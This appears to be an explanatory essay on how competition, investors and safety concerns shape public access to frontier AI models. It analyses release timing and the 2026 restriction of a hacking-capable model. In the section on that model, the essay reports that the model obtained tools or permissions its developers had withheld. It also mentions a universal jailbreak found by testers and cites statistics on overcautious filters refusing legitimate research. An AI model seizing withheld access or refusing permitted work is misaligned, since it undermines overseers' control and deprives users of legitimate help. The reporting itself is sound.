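# Whether competition and public pressure keep frontier AI broadly accessible

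## What broad access means and how it can shrink

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model that led the field eighteen months ago may be ordinary today. Lawmakers need a more fixed definition. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build such models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

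Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called its weights (or parameters). Anyone who has the weights and enough specialised chips can run the model. Most labs keep the weights to themselves and let customers send requests to the labs' own machines. Ordinary users do this through an app, while developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word.

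Broad access means that almost anyone can use a model close to the best one soon after a lab finishes it. For several years this was roughly true. Then in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend or run critical software, and the gap between what labs use and what the public can buy began to matter in practice.

### From training to outside users

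OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access to it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

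Companies can take months to release a working model. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself with software tools. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, so an unreleased model is not always a product held back from the market.

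Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition suits comparing insiders' access with outsiders', because a lab keeps using a model after it goes on sale, and its staff may have it on better terms than customers do.

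Much of the difference lies in safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. Kwon and Casper note that labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal models may also have permission to change experimental code or start training runs on the company's computers, and employees can sometimes rewrite the standing instructions that govern a model's behaviour. Customers normally get neither the helpful-only versions nor these permissions.

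### The range of access

Solaiman (2023) argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that release is a scale with six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and that each level trades the risks of misuse against the risks of concentrated power. Five forms of access matter most for who can use frontier models.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | Who can study or modify it | Can the lab withdraw it? |
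|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The lab's staff, sometimes a few outside testers | The lab's staff | Yes, at once |
| Restricted release | Organisations or people whom the lab or a government has chosen or vetted | Mainly the lab; vetted users may get a version with fewer safeguards | Yes, for one user or for all |
| General release through an app | Almost anyone who accepts the terms and pays | Users can study the answers but cannot change the model | Yes |
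| General release through an API | Almost any developer, and the customers of that developer's products | Developers can test it at scale and build tools around it; they can retrain it only where the lab sells that service | Yes, usually after notice |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware and the skill | No, once people have copies |

The third column groups together quite different arrangements. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, split access into three choices: which part of the model a lab shares (answers, weights, training data), what people may do with it (query, inspect or retrain it), and who gets permission. A lab can therefore be open in one respect and restrictive in another. Even a downloadable model may not be fully open, a term *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves for releases in which the developer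 also publishes the source code, the training data and all the documentation.

Unlike the forms of access above them in the table, open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released. While a model runs on the lab's machines, the lab can enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut people off. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to Toby Shevlane. Notice periods give customers some protection. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired products, promises at least six months' warning before a generally available model is removed from the API. Models labeled "preview" may be removed after about two weeks' notice, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic suspended its newest models altogether for a time in 2026. Kembery and colleagues point out that copies of open weights can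 spread worldwide and stay in use indefinitely, and that the developer can no longer see who uses them or for what.

One model can also take several of these forms at once, so "Has the lab released it?" is often too coarse a question. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a similar split for GPT-6 Astra in September, with a broad release but the strongest cybersecurity capabilities limited at first to trusted testers.

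### Five ways for outsiders to fall behind

*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay, lists five sources of a "model access gap" in descending order of expected severity. It focuses on safety researchers and auditors outside the labs, but the same five sources also affect a student or a shopkeeper.

The simplest way access can shrink is for a lab not to release a model. A small software company with a stubborn bug might pay for the best coding model in the world. But if that model is unreleased, like Model 2, the company can't use it at any price, even though the lab's own engineers can.

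Delay is a milder restriction, because the model does eventually become available. A student who read about Mythos Preview in April 2026 had to wait until June for Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale. She may have handed in her thesis by then. The essay argues that such waits mattered little until 2026, because each model was only slightly better than the last.

Safeguards can restrict access to a model even after its release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, because it did not yet have a filter precise enough to tell harmless biology from dangerous biology. A student asking how a virus shell carries a gene therapy into a cell could therefore have received the weaker model's answer. App users saw a notice when the switch happened, while API customers by default got a refusal with a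 reason. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, but the share could be higher for biologists, since most of their questions may fall in the restricted area.

The essay predicted that safeguards would matter little. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One reported that cybersecurity filters had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems, and another, who works on strategy at the research group Forethought, was often blocked while just reviewing documents. These are anecdotes, but they come from the people the essay was about. The filters have since improved. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November, produced about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

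Cost and usage limits reduce access less visibly. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reported in November that Anthropic's Pro subscribers can use Fable 5.2 for up to half of their weekly allowance. A freelance translator who reaches that limit on Wednesday pays extra or finishes the week with a weaker model.

The last source of the gap is the lack of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a user's own examples. An insurance office might want a model that sorts claims exactly as its senior clerks do. Lab staff can retrain their models for a task like that, while customers mostly depend on what the lab sells. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop active customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. The service trailed the frontier even before that. In *OpenAI is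 winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer complained that it covered only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini, both older models. *Model access for third-parties* ranks this source of the gap lowest, on the grounds that labs already train their models hard on tasks like coding and that much of the skill carries over to other work.

The last three sources explain why it helps to speak of effective access, meaning what a user can do with a model given its price, usage limits and safeguards. A lab can keep a model on general release and still greatly reduce effective access.

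### Measuring breadth

Four quantities capture most of this. The delay between internal and public use is the simplest to define and among the hardest to observe. The public record shows a delay of at least about two months for Anthropic's Mythos-class models, from the restricted release in April to the general release in June, but staff were using the technology before April. Kwon and Casper stress that customers and journalists don't notice internal use the way they notice a public launch. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report how their internal models score on public tests and how much of their internal computing those models use.

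The share of people eligible to use a model is easier to establish. It should count everyone who is allowed to use the model, which can be far more people than actually do. The share is close to 100% for an app on general sale in a country, and close to zero for Mythos 5.

Price comparisons should use a fixed task, because a lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. A job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 cost $4.50 at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40, the same number of tokens costs $3.60. If the newer model needed a quarter more tokens for the same job, the job would cost $4.50 again.

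The fourth measure is the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a lab uses itself and the best one the public can use. The gap varies by subject. Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 on most work, but on cybersecurity tasks the filters bring it down to about the level of Opus 4.8. The gap is also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models. In November, NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* relayed an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models well beyond their public ones. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, but the NDTV Profit account gave no figure for the difference.

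### Why a constant delay can mean a growing gap

The capability gap between a lab's best model and the best one available to the public can grow even if the release delay stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a lab keeps each new model to itself for exactly three months, and capability is the longest programming job, in hours of human work, that a model can finish alone. The lab's best model starts at 10 hours. That figure rises by 1 hour a month for the first six months, 2 hours a month for the next six and 4 hours a month for the six after that.

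| Month | Monthly progress until then | Lab's best model | Public's best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 hour | 16 hours | 13 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 2 hours | 28 hours | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 52 hours | 40 hours | 12 hours |

The gap quadruples even though the lab has not changed its policy and the public's model keeps improving, because the gap equals the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. If the lab cut its delay to six weeks by month 18, the gap would still be 6 hours, twice what it was at month 6.

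The gap can also be measured as a ratio, which is arguably fairer because 12 hours matter less to a model that can already do 40. In the example the ratio rises too, but only from 1.23 to 1.30. If capability doubled steadily every six months, the ratio would not rise at all, because a three-month delay would always leave the lab ahead by a factor of about 1.4. The ratio rises only when the doublings come faster, as *Model access for third-parties* assumes in its forecasts.

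Each time a lab finishes a model, it chooses a form of access, a release date, a price and a set of safeguards. Rivals, customers, governments and the lab's own need for the model and for chips all influence that choice, in different directions. Which of these forces push a lab towards general release, and under what conditions do they prevail? For a release to count as broad access, people outside the lab must be able to use something close to its best model, without a long wait, at a price they can afford and with safeguards that leave it useful for ordinary work.

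## How competition between labs rewards release

A lab that finishes a model better than anything on sale can release it at once or hold it back. If no other company could build anything similar for years, holding it back would only postpone some income. But if a rival is a few months behind, the lab can lose customers by waiting, and with them the money for its next model.

### What a lab loses by waiting

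Suppose two labs finish equally good new models in March, but one starts selling immediately and the other waits until June. The slower lab first loses the customers who can leave most easily. Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers brought in about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5% each, so losing even one would noticeably reduce revenue.

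Developers who build products on a model are slower to leave it, but also harder to win back. A company that runs its customer-service software on one lab's model writes instructions to suit that model, tests the answers and works out what each conversation costs. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of demand for hosted models, found that old and new versions were in use side by side and suggested that work of this kind, already done, was a likely reason. The data are a single snapshot, so they can't show how long anyone stays. Still, a developer who does this work in April for the only new model on the market has little reason to repeat it in June for one that is no better.

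The lost sales then affect the next model. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. A lab that skips a release therefore soon depends on products its customers are already replacing. It has less to spend on chips and staff, so its next model may be later or weaker.

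A rival's release can change a lab's plans within weeks. After Google launched Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". The company paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so staff could improve ChatGPT faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*.

### The stock-market listings of 2026

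Investors make it harder for a lab to delay a release, because they buy its shares expecting its sales to keep growing. Until 2026, the investors in the specialist labs were mostly private funds and large technology companies. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic followed on November 19. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

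Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). While it was preparing for the sale, investors had reacted quickly to slower growth. Quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, and TechCentral.ie linked the slowdown to a drop in the expected valuation from $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributed much of the slowdown to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

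Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could leave the company short of cash, because customers pay for what they use while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed. The danger is not immediate, since only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale. It could afford to hold a model back for a few months, but several years of slow growth would be harder to afford.

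Shareholders have little formal power to hurry Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust without a financial stake chooses most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law weigh its public mission against its investors' profits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But the shares opened about a third above their issue price that day. The promise would be harder to keep in a quarter when a rival wins customers while Anthropic holds back a finished model, because the company would still have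 to pay for computing despite the founders' voting majority.

The record before the listing is mixed. In September, shortly before it published its prospectus, Anthropic launched versions of Fable and Mythos with looser safeguards. According to Axios, the new versions interrupted medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. That was a large gain in effective access, but customers' complaints about refusals were reason enough for the change without a listing. The same week, OpenAI, which was also seeking investors, announced its limits on Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

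### A model of release timing

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what is lost by delaying a release. The paper is a preprint that its author labels "preliminary and incomplete", and one of its main statements needs correcting. It is still useful because it separates the reasons to wait from the reasons to hurry.

Two firms start developing an AI system at time 0, and each chooses a time t at which to release it. A firm's payoff is

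e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

The system's quality, q(t), rises with development time, but more and more slowly. Customers value that quality at v(q). The factor e^(−rt) discounts later income, so with r = 0.1, income one unit of time away loses about a tenth of its value. The firm's market share is s. The firm that releases first gets a share α, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, each gets half. The size of α depends on what keeps customers with the first seller, such as habit, brand or the work they have put into its product.

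In Qi's example, quality at time t is q = 1 − e^(−gt), where the development speed g is 1, and value equals quality. Quality therefore starts at zero, reaches 63% of its maximum after one unit of time, and then approaches 100% more and more slowly.

A firm without a rival has the whole market whenever it releases, so s = 1. It should wait as long as quality's proportional growth rate exceeds the 10% discount rate. That growth rate is e^(−t)/(1 − e^(−t)), which falls to 0.1 when e^(−t) = 1/11. The firm therefore releases at t = ln 11, or about 2.40, with quality at 91% and a payoff of 0.715.

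Now add a second firm and let α be 0.6. If both plan to release at 2.40, each expects half the market and a payoff of 0.358. Either could release a moment earlier, take 60% and earn 0.429. The other firm can foresee this and go earlier still, and so on. The undercutting stops when going first pays no better than going second. A firm that has already lost the race has no reason to hurry, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 40% of 0.715, which is 0.286. Going first earns 0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), and that reaches 0.286 at about t = 0.72. Qi calls this the preemption time. A larger first-mover advantage brings it forward:

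| First mover's share (α) | Preemption time | Quality at that time | Payoff from leading then, or following at 2.40 | Payoff to each firm if both release then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 51% | 0.286 | 0.238 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 32% | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 18% | 0.143 | 0.089 |

If one unit of time were six months, a monopolist would release after about 14 months. With a rival, the first release would come after about four months at α = 0.6 and after five weeks at α = 0.8. These numbers are illustrative because Qi did not estimate α or the speed of development from data.

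Qi's main proposition has both firms releasing at the preemption time, but the last column of the table shows that this is a mistake. If both did so at α = 0.6, each would earn 0.238, and either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40. The second firm does wait in Qi's own example, and also in the classic analysis that the paper adapts, Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In that analysis, the threat of being overtaken pushes the leader to move earlier, until both firms earn the same. Competition thus brings the first release forward from 2.40 to 0.72 but does not speed up the second.

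The correction weakens some of Qi's evidence. Qi presents November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models, as a striking confirmation that rivals release together. The paper dates these releases from November 12 to 24, and a game with one leader and one patient follower does not predict such a cluster anyway. More likely, labs keep nearly finished models ready and release them in response to one another. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI had repeatedly issued an update shortly after a competitor displaced it at the top of a popular ranking.

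Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may wait and move late if going first gains them little enough. This cannot happen in Qi's version, because the first firm gains the whole extra share even if it is only a moment ahead. Real customers take longer to switch, so the pressure on real labs is probably weaker than the table suggests. But real labs, unlike Qi's firms, can improve a model after releasing it, so they give up less by releasing early. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months.

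### When the reward for release weakens

Qi assumes that the rival is close. A slower rival would let the leader wait longer before releasing. With α = 0.6, a second firm developing at half the leader's speed would not want to go first until about t = 1.14, so the leader can safely wait until just before then instead of releasing at 0.72. If the rival works at a tenth of the leader's speed, the leader can wait until about 2.37, almost as long as a monopolist. Qi instead concludes that a faster leader hurries more, but the formula behind that result compares the fast firm's payoff from leading with the slow firm's payoff from following, a choice neither firm ever faces.

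How close a race is depends partly on whether a firm that is behind can jump ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start lets one firm scare off all the others, but competition stays vigorous when leapfrogging is possible. Such jumps happen in AI, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched a model that Anthropic was still restricting.

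Qi also assumes that a firm earns nothing from a model until it goes on sale. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model of AI firms, where internal capabilities bring profits only after a delay. In practice, labs do use unreleased models for their own work. This alone does not discourage release, since a lab can keep using a model after it starts selling it. Release becomes less attractive when it reduces the value of internal use, for example because customers take up the chips or rivals learn from the model's answers. In Qi's example, the discount rate is 10%, so waiting loses the lab less than a tenth of the finished product's full market value per unit of time. If keeping the model exclusive earned the lab at least a tenth, it would never release the model, with or without a rival.

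The least realistic assumption in Qi's model is that danger falls as quality rises, so that a perfect system is harmless. That suits a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, but a model that is better at finding security holes is also more useful to attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) starts from the problem that releasing such a model to everyone on the same day favours attackers, who need only one working exploit, while software defenders must build and test a repair. The paper models a lab that can give defenders a head start, and finds this to be the lab's best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases. These percentages are rough because the estimates behind the simulations came from language models.

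In Qi's model, harm to outsiders does not enter the firms' payoffs, so it affects which release date would be best for society but not when firms release. If harm grows with quality, extra development time no longer makes the release safer, and Qi's argument that competition brings unsafe models to market too soon is much weaker. The lab's incentive changes only when it bears part of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. A better model then brings in more revenue but also exposes the lab to larger losses. If those losses grow faster than revenue, the lab has a reason to restrict its best models while selling its ordinary ones to everybody.

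Competition limits how long such a restriction lasts. Qi extends the model to staged releases, which start with a small group of users and later open to everyone, and finds that a larger first-mover advantage shortens the stage of limited access.

Qi also assumes that each firm has a single model, a simplification that matters greatly for broad access. A real lab may have several, and it can keep its customers by selling any model they prefer to the rival's product. If its best model is a year ahead of the competition, it can sell a weaker one and still win. In August 2026, Anthropic was competing hard for business customers while its staff worked with the unreleased Model 2. Under competition, the best model available to the public therefore depends much more on what other labs are selling than on what a lab has internally.

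### How close the leaders are

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' blind comparisons. The four leading labs were so close that users would have preferred the top lab's answer to the fourth lab's only about 58% of the time.

Since then the lead has kept changing hands. TechCentral.ie observed in October 2026 that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had stayed on top for long, and Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models "may narrow". Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found that large jumps in the best score on a broad index of model ability were typically about three and a half months apart between November 2025 and August 2026. If the next jump comes that long after a lab finishes its model, waiting three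 months to release it leaves the lab about two weeks to sell the best model.

Anthropic had a weak summer in 2026, but in late October thezvi judged its new Opus 5.5 to be clearly the best model available, and expected that lead to be safe only until OpenAI's next releases, 6.2 Astra and Sol.

### How readily customers switch

Ordinary users are not very loyal to one AI assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people about the assistants they used. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two assistants and 53% used three or more. ChatGPT, the first to become popular, was still the most widely used, at 67% of all respondents against 48% for Gemini. But 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant had come from ChatGPT. The sample was small, and the respondents were unusually interested in technology, so the general public probably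 switches less.

In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products and the Microsoft products built on OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI. If that is treated as the first mover's share, α in Qi's model would be about 0.7. In the model, the first mover keeps that share permanently, but OpenAI lost its lead among business customers less than two and a half years later.

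Developers adopt new models quickly, but a new model does not always take customers from rivals. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many labs' models through one connection. Use of each new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 mainly drew customers from its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, and another release caused no obvious fall in demand for existing models. A lab gains less from releasing early when its new model mostly replaces its own old one, though it may still need the release to keep those customers from switching to a rival.

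Some large customers are harder for rival labs to win over. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that the cost of switching does not fall over time. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which companies have built into their testing and compliance systems. Customers who were with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. This is good evidence that few of them left altogether, but weaker evidence of loyalty, because in a market growing this fast they could also have started paying another lab.

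Many customers do not want the best model. Tunguz found that about 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter went to models well short of the best available. OpenRouter's figures probably understate demand for the top models, because they leave out customers who buy directly from the labs. A month after Fable 5 launched, it accounted for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11% of their spending. A lab could therefore withhold its most expensive model for a while and keep most of its traffic.

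The evidence suggests that being first to market gives a lab a moderate advantage that fades within months or a few years. Competition therefore rewards steady releases more than being first. The case for rushing out an unfinished model is weaker, because labs rarely fail because they came second. Long gaps between releases are expensive, though, because customers who already use two or three labs' models can shift their spending without signing up for anything new.

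### Whether the market will keep several rivals

All of this depends on labs having rivals, and Korinek and Vipra argue that the economics of AI may not favour many of them. Training a frontier model is a huge fixed cost, which a lab must pay before it sells anything. Adapting the model to a particular trade adds a smaller fixed cost, and answering each request costs comparatively little. A lab with twice the customers can therefore spread the training bill over twice the sales. The same model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so a large general lab has an advantage over specialists. Spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year, a rate that multiplies the bill by nearly 30 in three years.

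Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition at the time. Prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running the models, close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price falls to running cost. Customers benefit, but labs have nothing left to pay for training, so they must raise outside money, set their product apart, or drop out.

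Events since 2024 support the part of the argument about costs. Anthropic has made $895 billion of commitments, far more than most companies could. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company admits in its prospectus that it competes for chips with richer firms that build their own models. It also relies on those firms to reach customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft handled 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). All three are its investors, suppliers, sales agents and competitors, and they could favour their own models.

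However, the market has not tipped towards a single winner. Korinek and Vipra noted that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Anthropic was too small in 2023 to have its own entry in their market-share chart, yet by June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed it ahead of OpenAI and xAI, while warning that the lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic's lead has not freed it from price competition. It cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026, two months after OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80%, and cheap downloadable models add to the pressure. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third. The surviving companies cover such losses by selling shares to investors, who will still provide tens of billions of dollars, but only to a few companies.

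The most likely outcome on this evidence is a small group of very large labs, which may be enough to keep releases coming. Qi extends the model to more than two firms by dividing the followers' share among them. At α = 0.6, the first release then comes at about 0.18 with four firms, 0.28 with three, 0.72 with two and 2.40 with one. Going from four firms to three would therefore barely delay the first release, while going from two to one would more than triple the wait. The figures for three and four firms are less secure because Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the equal payoffs the calculation assumes are not guaranteed beyond two firms, but the pattern is plausible. Gan (2026) reaches a similar result about the pace of research in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where more labs usually make each lab race harder.

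## Models restricted because they could do harm

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market because it was too good at breaking into computers, even though competition gives a lab strong reasons to sell its best model. OpenAI matched the model within weeks, and in June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. This episode is the most direct test of whether a rival can undo a restriction that a lab has imposed for safety reasons.

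### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Nearly all software contains vulnerabilities, mistakes that let an outsider crash it, steal data or take control. Finding them takes skill, and writing an exploit, the code that turns a vulnerability into an attack, usually takes more. Mythos Preview did both with little human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reported that the search that uncovered it cost about $20,000 in computing.

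The bigger advance was in writing exploits. In a test on one component of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. The test overstates the danger to real users, because it left out Firefox's other layers of defence and most of the successes relied on two flaws that the browser's developers have since fixed.

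On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to repair software. The 11 outside partners included Google, Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release other models of that class once safeguards could block their most dangerous answers. Anthropic was the first lab since OpenAI, which held back GPT-2 in 2019, to delay a major language model for fear of harm to society.

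The model's own conduct was a second reason for caution. Understanding AI noted that Mythos Preview had several times obtained tools or permissions that Anthropic's staff had withheld. A programming assistant running on a customer's own computer could do serious damage by doing this, even if the customer meant no harm. Security experts at large companies were more likely to notice and contain such behaviour.

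Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, predicted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other companies would release models with powers similar to Mythos's in six to 18 months.

### OpenAI catches up

About two weeks later, in late April, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release. By April 30, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found the model's hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was available to everyone.

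The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes two kinds of test that the institute used. The first was a set of 95 separate security puzzles at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Slightly older models such as GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%) solved far fewer.

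The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. Each model started without a password and had to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since two equally good models could easily differ by one success. The network had no security staff or monitoring, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended companies.

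GPT-5.5 was as capable as the model that Glasswing partners had, but OpenAI sold it with safeguards against harmful requests, so the public did not get everything the partners had. The institute's researchers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. In late April, a skilled attacker might therefore have been able to get an attack from GPT-5.5, though ordinary customers could not get one simply by asking.

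Skilled attackers may not have needed either model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when the user gave it more help.

Anthropic did not react by releasing Mythos Preview. In early June it expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic still ruled out publicly releasing models like Mythos Preview because its safeguards were not good enough. A week later, on June 9, the company launched Claude Fable 5.

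### One model in two versions

By then OpenAI had shown another way to handle a model with dangerous abilities. On May 7, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, available only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, they could use it to hunt for bugs, study malicious software and test their own organisations' defences, but it still refused to write malware or steal passwords. Programmes that give vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of it, are known as trusted access.

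Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both labs have since launched their strongest models this way.

| General release (2026) | Version for the public | Freer version | Who got the freer version first |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (from May) | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Existing Glasswing partners |
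| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations in the United States |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with advanced cybersecurity access | A small group of testers |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Members of Anthropic's verification programmes |

The Futurum Group analysts' note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash among the models whose most capable cybersecurity settings require separate permission.

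The arrangement lets a lab restrict particular tasks instead of a whole model. In April a translator could not use Mythos Preview because it could also write exploits. In June she could use Fable 5's full capabilities for translation, and the restrictions mainly affected people who worked in security or biology.

### Filters with a safety margin

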